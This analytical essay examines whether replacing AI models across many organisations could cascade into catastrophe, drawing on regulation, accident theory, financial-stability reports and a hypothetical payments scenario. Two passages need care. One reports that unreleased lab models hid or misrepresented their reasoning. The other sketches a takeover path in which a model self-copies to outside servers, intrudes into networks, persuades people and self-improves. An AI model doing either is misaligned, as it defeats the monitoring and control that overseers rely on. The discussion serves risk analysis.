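Nobody has shown that the procedure works for a change of model. The simulation used artificial data and tested only the failure of one agent. The register blocked the six agents that depended on it and left the other ten running. If all 17 ran on the same model, the procedure would suspend them all on the same day when a new version replaced the old one. The company could avoid this outage by running the pinned old version while it tests the new one, if the supplier offers both.

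The tests may also miss what matters most in a team, because they examine each agent separately. Srinivasan and colleagues found that a model's results as a single agent did not predict how safely a team of its copies would work. The drift score also relies on the agent's written reasoning, which Narayanan and Nagaraj themselves treat only as a rough indication of how it reached its answer.

### Approval in advance: medical devices and the EU AI Act

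Checking every change from scratch is wasteful when most changes are small and expected, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices that use AI get approval for a range of changes in advance. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, makers submit a plan that describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their effects.

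The maker then needs no new application for each change the plan covers, although some other changes still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). For example, a plan might let a company use images from a new scanner to retrain a program that looks for tumours, as long as the program still finds 95% of them. The FDA issued its initial guidance in December 2024 and the final version on 18 August 2025 (National Law Review, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, 2025).

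The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A provider has to repeat its assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning in use do not count if the provider defined and documented them beforehand. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

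The FDA reviews a device maker's plan before approving it, whereas under the AI Act many providers assess their own systems. Neither set of rules would cover the kitchen-appliance shop or most of the software in the earlier cases.

Both work best for changes that someone can describe in advance, which is hard to do for a capability jump. Suppose the shop adopted its own plan, which let it install any new model that got at least 99% of 500 stored refund cases right. A model could pass and then begin to book couriers, which no refund case tests. The plan would be safer if it also listed the actions the agent may take and required fresh approval for any others. The shop would then lose some of the benefit of a better model on the first day, but it would find out what the model can do before the courier firm was affected.

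### Small steps or a longer head start

Holding a model back gives other people time to prepare, but the developer's internal models keep improving. On Epoch AI's general index, models gain about 14 points a year. If a developer releases a new model every two months, each adds about 2.3 points. If it releases nothing for eight months and then releases its newest model, the public gets more than nine points at once.

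A constant delay does not have this effect. If a developer releases every model six months late, each release still adds 2.3 points, and the public stays seven points behind. The jump grows only when the delay lengthens and then ends, for instance because a competitor has released something similar. A fixed, predictable delay therefore avoids much of the problem, although the developer keeps a permanent lead over everyone else.

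Such a gap already exists. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic's staff heavily used an unreleased model that was noticeably better at many internal tasks. The company described it as one of many experimental versions it never meant to release. The improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues for gradual deployment. The company once expected AI to become powerful enough to transform the world at a single moment, and it withheld GPT-2 in 2019 partly to practise for that moment. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems. It therefore thinks the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from how people use the current one, and that gradual release also gives society time to adapt. OpenAI says it may still limit some future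 models to trusted users.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he thought OpenAI's argument favoured releasing models unless there was indisputable evidence of immediate danger. GPT-2 is also a poor example of an alternative to staged release, since OpenAI released it in stages over nine months.

The case for gradual deployment depends on early failures being small and recoverable. OpenAI cites its experience with the long-task model as support, because real use revealed problems that tests had missed. But those problems appeared during limited use by OpenAI's own staff, so the episode supports a restricted release just as well.

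Paul Christiano made a related argument about agents in 2023, when companies were spending billions on larger models and far less on turning them into agents. He warned of an overhang, meaning that a small investment in better agent software could produce a large, sudden gain. Developing agents early, he argued, would use up the easy improvements while the models were still fairly weak.

He roughly estimated that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents might slow it by half a day later, because fewer easy improvements would remain, though he found anything from zero to 0.9 days plausible. He also guessed that an extra day once AI is very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day now. On these figures, the half day gained later offsets the day lost now, so faster work on agents is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. He was much more confident about publishing what agents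 can do. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of better public understanding were five to ten times as large as the harm from any acceleration.

Christiano also thought agents would be relatively safe because people can follow the steps they take. Critics replied that developers would increasingly train whole agents by trial and error, which makes their steps harder to follow. His safety argument looks weaker now. His point about overhang does not depend on it, but the situation has partly reversed. Companies have since built the agent software. That early work removed the overhang he described but helped create another, which often consists of tools that could do more with a better model, as at Mozilla.

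By late 2026, some people inside the laboratories doubted that small steps were still possible. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and that staff had found the most advanced models difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some of these models reportedly hid their reasoning or gave a misleading version of it, which would also undermine the kind of monitoring that Narayanan and Nagaraj propose.

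Some of the staff thought researchers could solve the problem, others wanted to keep the strongest models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, but it also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

A laboratory that stops releasing models can still use them internally to speed up work on their successors, so the gap between internal and public ability may grow faster than before. Stopping training would prevent this, but only at the laboratories that stopped. Competitors and developers of open-weight models could continue training, and the time gained would depend on how far behind they were.

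Some of Mills's sources favour a compromise in which the companies keep their strongest models in-house and sell products based on them for fields such as science and mathematics. Each product could have narrow permissions and be tested by its developer for one kind of work. The public would get the results of a much stronger model without being able to examine it, so outsiders would have little warning of what the next product could do.

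## Could such a cascade become a catastrophe?

None of the model replacements described so far caused a catastrophe, if that word means deaths on a large scale or the lasting loss of services that a society cannot do without. The fear that a future one could do so rests on an argument with six premises:

1. Some model replacements suddenly make a system far more capable.
2. The new ability has live access to important systems.
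3. Those systems are tightly connected, so a change in one quickly reaches others.
4. Many systems change within the same weeks.
5. People cannot find the cause and stop the effects in time.
6. Nobody can undo the harm.

A cascade could become a catastrophe only if the model can reach important systems, people fail to stop or repair the damage in time, and the harm is irreversible. It also requires either tight connections between systems or simultaneous change across them. These two conditions can partly substitute for each other, though the outcome is worse with both. CrowdStrike's file crashed 8.5 million computers without spreading from one to another, and a single faulty system at the centre of a dense network could do great damage without any shared update.

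A large jump in capability matters less than it seems to. The new model has to behave differently to cause harm, but ordinary updates also change behaviour, and Knight Capital's losses came from old code. A lead of a few months over the trend, like the one measured for Mythos Preview, mainly makes it more likely that nobody has prepared for the change.

Multiplying guesses about these conditions can badly understate the risk. Suppose someone estimates a 30% chance for each of access, spread, failed intervention and irreversible harm. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them hold is about 0.8%. But a company that hurries to give its agents broad access may also neglect monitoring and backups. If access still has a 30% chance but each later condition has a 70% chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance of all four is about 10%.

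### Accidents as a normal result of complexity

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He classified systems by their complexity and coupling. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that operators do not expect and cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one step quickly forces the next, leaving little room to delay or improvise. A university is complex but loosely coupled, a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled.

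At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room made the valve appear shut, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators concluded that the reactor held too much water and cut the emergency supply. Perrow called such accidents normal because the structure of the system makes them inevitable, even if they are rare.

Safety devices can make matters worse by adding parts that interact. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, a metal plate installed as a safety measure came loose in 1966 and blocked coolant flow. Perrow also argued that an organisation cannot fully combine the local freedom to improvise needed in a complex system with the strict central control needed in a tightly coupled one.

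Replacing a model can make a system more complex, because nobody yet knows how the new model interacts with the old checks, notes and tools. Agents that act within seconds also tighten the coupling between its parts. Knight's engineers faced both problems when they misread the fault and spread it to seven more servers. By contrast, the queue of unpatched software flaws is frustrating but gives people time, because a report can wait.

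Perrow's theory gives no probabilities and no scale for measuring complexity or coupling before an accident happens. He blamed the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl on ordinary failures of equipment and management, so he did not count them as normal accidents. Some of the worst accidents can therefore happen without any unexpected interaction.

### A fictional cascade

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a 2025 essay, describes a hypothetical cascade in July 2028 that kills hundreds of people. A minor bug disables a large internet provider, and companies' AI agents start renting servers elsewhere. Agents at the other providers interpret the surge in requests as an attack and lock out new customers. Companies switch to their own servers, which raises electricity demand, and the utilities' agents impose blackouts. Driverless cars pull over and block ambulances, while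 investors' agents trade on the confusion until the authorities close the markets.

Every agent in the story does what its owner wants, so testing each one alone would not reveal the danger. The essay presents its story as fiction, and some of the causal steps look weak. For instance, moving work from a provider's data centres to companies' own servers might mostly shift electricity demand rather than increase it.

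The essay compares the danger to a "flash crash". In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Trading in one important futures contract paused automatically for five seconds just before the recovery. Tightly coupled markets can fall very fast, but a crude interruption may be enough to stop the fall.

### Sudden danger from gradual progress

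Another argument that a catastrophe is possible concerns a single very capable model. To take control from people, a model might have to copy itself to outside servers, break into networks, persuade people and improve its own abilities. The success rates multiply, as they do for the steps of the simulated attack. If each of the four rises from 50% to 90%, the chance that the whole plan works rises from 6% to 66%. If one ability develops late, the others keep improving in the meantime, so a model that gains the last ability could already be strong at the other three.

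At a 6% success rate, though, 94% of attempts fail, and people could learn from those failures. They would miss these warnings only if the weaker model made no attempts or hid its failures. If one ability arrives late, researchers also have time to study the others. This route to catastrophe depends less on tight connections between companies, but unlike the cascade in the essay, it requires a model, or someone using it, to pursue a harmful plan.

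### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, dispute the premise about access. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish better models from the products built on them, and both from the slower process of organisations adopting those products and changing how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. A survey they cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

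They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators and organisations there demand evidence of safety. They cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in practice. In their view, such failures give organisations good reason to go slowly, and rules often follow accidents, as new trading limits followed the flash crash.

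This is strong evidence against AI first entering critical work suddenly, but weaker evidence against a sudden change when a new model replaces an old one. An organisation may take five years to connect its first agent to important records, but the next model has that access on its first day.

Safety rules also tend to cover a system's official purpose better than the ordinary software it depends on. CrowdStrike's program was not a medical device, yet its failure coincided with disruptions at a third of the hospitals in one study. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more convincing for systems that directly control dangerous equipment than for general tools that affect it indirectly.

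### Weak links

Economists have a related reason to expect gradual change. Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory (1993) describes work in which the qualities of all the tasks multiply to give the value of the result, so one bad task can ruin the rest. Later work on weak links applies similar reasoning to growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate that automation will speed up US growth so gradually that output in 2040 will be only about 4% higher than it would be without the speedup.

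If a process has ten equally long stages and a better model makes nine of them ten times as fast, the whole process becomes only 5.3 times as fast. The unimproved stage limits how quickly a capability jump can transform a company, and it also limits an attacker whose plan needs ten stages.

A system that needs all its parts can fail when any one of them does. If each of ten parts independently has a 1% chance of failing, the whole system has an almost 10% chance of failing. Weak links therefore slow the benefits of a better model, but they don't give the same protection against accidental damage.

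### Organisations that rarely fail

Some organisations run dangerous and complicated systems with very few accidents. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, studied several of these "high-reliability organisations", including US air traffic control and aircraft carriers. On a carrier, several people watch the same landing, the crew trains constantly, and even a junior sailor can halt operations. When the pace rises, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. The same crew thus switches between central and local control, which is an answer to Perrow's conflict between the two.

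Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake caused the alarm to sound as the order for fighters carrying nuclear weapons to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights and stopped them. Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better, although in this case a person did stop the error from spreading.

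In the debate that followed, Perrow argued that the Berkeley group had studied organisations with unusual advantages, such as frequent practice, quick feedback on errors and leaders close to the danger. La Porte replied that the group had described how some organisations stay reliable and never claimed that good management could prevent every accident.

Both sides' observations matter for model replacements. Carrier crews repeat the same operation thousands of times, but a company that changes its model every two months has to keep relearning which mistakes to expect. A bank could practise shutting down an agent or returning to manual work, because those steps stay the same whichever model is running. It would find it much harder to gain as much experience of how a new model behaves.

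### What regulators say about shared models

Financial regulators have studied shared suppliers more closely than most other authorities. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates them internationally, published a report on reliance on a few outside providers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025). According to A-Team Insight, the FSB advises looking for many firms using the same data or pre-trained models, which could cause herding (firms all buying or selling together).

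The size of the danger depends on how similar the agents' decisions are. If 20 agents each buy or sell about one unit at random, their net trade has a standard deviation of about 4.5 units. If every pair of agents' decisions has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation rises to about 14.5 units, more than three times as much, although no single agent trades more.

In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that AI in markets posed no systemic risk at present (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Three months later, a parliamentary committee called for stress tests of AI-driven shocks (Gerace, 2026, *BOE, FCA must stress-test AI risks to financial system, lawmakers say*). The Bank's deputy governor, Breeden, replied in April that firms were not yet using advanced AI in a way that would create systemic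 risk, but that risks could rise rapidly (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

By June Breeden was more worried. In *Agents of change* (2026), she said of advances in finding software flaws, "We were surprised this Spring." She also said that having a person approve every action by an agent "is unlikely to be realistic" (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*), and asked whether firms should face stronger requirements to recover from cyberattacks (MLex, *Regulators should check whether current rules are fit for AI*, 2026).

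The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* sets out three scenarios for AI and cyber risk. In the best one, defenders keep the number of unrepaired flaws stable, but constant patching causes some outages, and firms come to depend on a handful of AI suppliers. In the middle one, large firms defend themselves well, but a failure or precautionary shutdown at a shared supplier affects many firms at once. In the worst one, attackers gain strong models quickly and flaws pile up. Firms then rush out untested repairs, suppliers cannot help all their customers at once, and disruption spreads through payments, trading and settlement. The Bank gives no probabilities for these scenarios.

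The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* warns that common technologies and providers are deepening the connections between firms, but the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. In an October survey reported in Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), agents supported human decisions at 80% of the firms that answered in full, could act within set restrictions at 46%, and had broad autonomy at only 2%. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reports that traders expect this caution to continue because they worry about rogue agents and value human relationships.

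### Stress tests and simulations

Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) and Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) describe several British exercises. The Bank of England is also working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which involves simulated markets.

| Exercise | Date | Design |
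|---|---|---|
| Industry simulation | October 2026 | A global cloud provider suffers a disruption |
| Authorities' exercise | December 2026 | Authorities coordinate their response to several incidents involving frontier AI |
| Operational stress test | 2027 | Firms and the wider sector respond to disruption related to frontier AI and restore services |
| Private-markets scenario | Ends in 2027 | A severe recession includes a fall in the value of AI companies |
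| Project Logos | Under way | AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets |

The Bank was also considering AI turmoil for its next system-wide scenario, but had not decided by October. None of these exercises, as described, begins with a shared model upgrade that works as intended. Project Logos could come closest to testing one if its researchers ran the same simulated market before and after replacing the agents' model and measured whether the agents' trades became more alike.

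### A payments network after an upgrade

A hypothetical payments network handles 10 million payments a day. Twelve of its 20 banks use one supplier's model to flag possible fraud. Those twelve send 6 million of the payments, of which about 6,000 are fraudulent. The old model holds 30,000 payments a day for human review and catches half of the frauds. The new model holds 60,000 and catches 90%, so it is much better at detecting fraud. It reaches all twelve banks in the same week.

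| Step | Support | Where people could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Twelve banks get the model in one week | Evidence: suppliers change defaults and retire old versions | Banks fix the version and switch on different dates |
| 2. The model holds twice as many payments | Analogy with other upgrades; the figure is a guess | Limits on the number of holds |
| 3. Reviewers fall behind | Analogy with software maintainers | Banks release small payments or restore the old model |
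| 4. Firms that are still waiting for money pay others late | Evidence that financial trouble spreads between firms; the scale is a guess | Overdrafts and short-term loans |
| 5. Customers' agents move deposits elsewhere | Analogy with fast bank runs | Limits on agents' access to accounts |
| 6. Banks delay payments to one another | Analogy with September 2001 | Central bank lending |
| 7. Payments stop for weeks and records are lost | Guesswork | Protected backups and manual payments |

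The reviewers can check 36,000 payments a day, so the backlog grows by 24,000 a day. After five days, 120,000 payments are waiting, and a newly held one takes more than three days to clear. Staff should notice this quickly, since customers complain when their money does not arrive. But even with the old model restored, the reviewers can reduce the backlog by only 6,000 payments a day, so clearing it would take another 20 days. If the banks restore the old model after one day, clearing the backlog takes four days.

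The kitchen-appliance shop might pay its courier firm late because it is waiting for one of these payments. Jacobson and von Schedvin (2015) found a more severe version of this effect in Swedish data, where a customer's bankruptcy made its suppliers more likely to fail. If each delayed payment causes an average of 0.5 further delays, the 24,000 extra held payments a day lead to 48,000 late payments, including the original 24,000. That is about 0.5% of the network's total, which is a serious nuisance but far from a collapse.

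The damage could grow faster if customers lose confidence. Silicon Valley Bank lost $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, in one day in March 2023, and AI agents weren't involved. If customers with 5% of a bank's deposits let agents move their money, and 60% of that money leaves in a day, the bank loses 3% of its deposits, which a sound bank should be able to pay out. If those customers hold 30% of the deposits instead, the bank loses 18% and may need emergency help. Some financial institutions already restrict outside agents' access to accounts, which would slow these withdrawals.

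Banks also rely on incoming payments to fund outgoing ones, so they can all end up waiting for each other. McAndrews and Potter (2002), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, described this happening after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which damaged banks' communications. The Federal Reserve lent banks more than $45 billion on 12 September, and payments recovered. Such lending works even if nobody yet understands the original fault, provided the central bank's own systems are running and it knows which banks are sound.

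Even a long stoppage might fall short of a catastrophe. A strike closed Ireland's main banks for more than six months in 1970, and people kept trading by passing cheques to one another, often relying on shopkeepers and publicans who knew them. This would be much harder in a country where people use little cash and buy from strangers online. Large numbers of people would probably die only if deliveries of food, fuel or medicine stopped, and a government could order suppliers to keep delivering on credit.

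A catastrophe would therefore require something worse than a backlog. Suppose the same model also corrects mismatched account records, and the upgrade causes it to make wrong corrections at all twelve banks. Normally the sender's bank, the recipient's bank and the network each have a record of a payment, so staff can find an error by comparing them. If agents have changed all three, only older copies are reliable. Nobody has shown that an upgrade would cause this. Banks can still guard against it, without predicting how a new model will behave, by keeping copies that no agent can alter and regularly practising restoring them.
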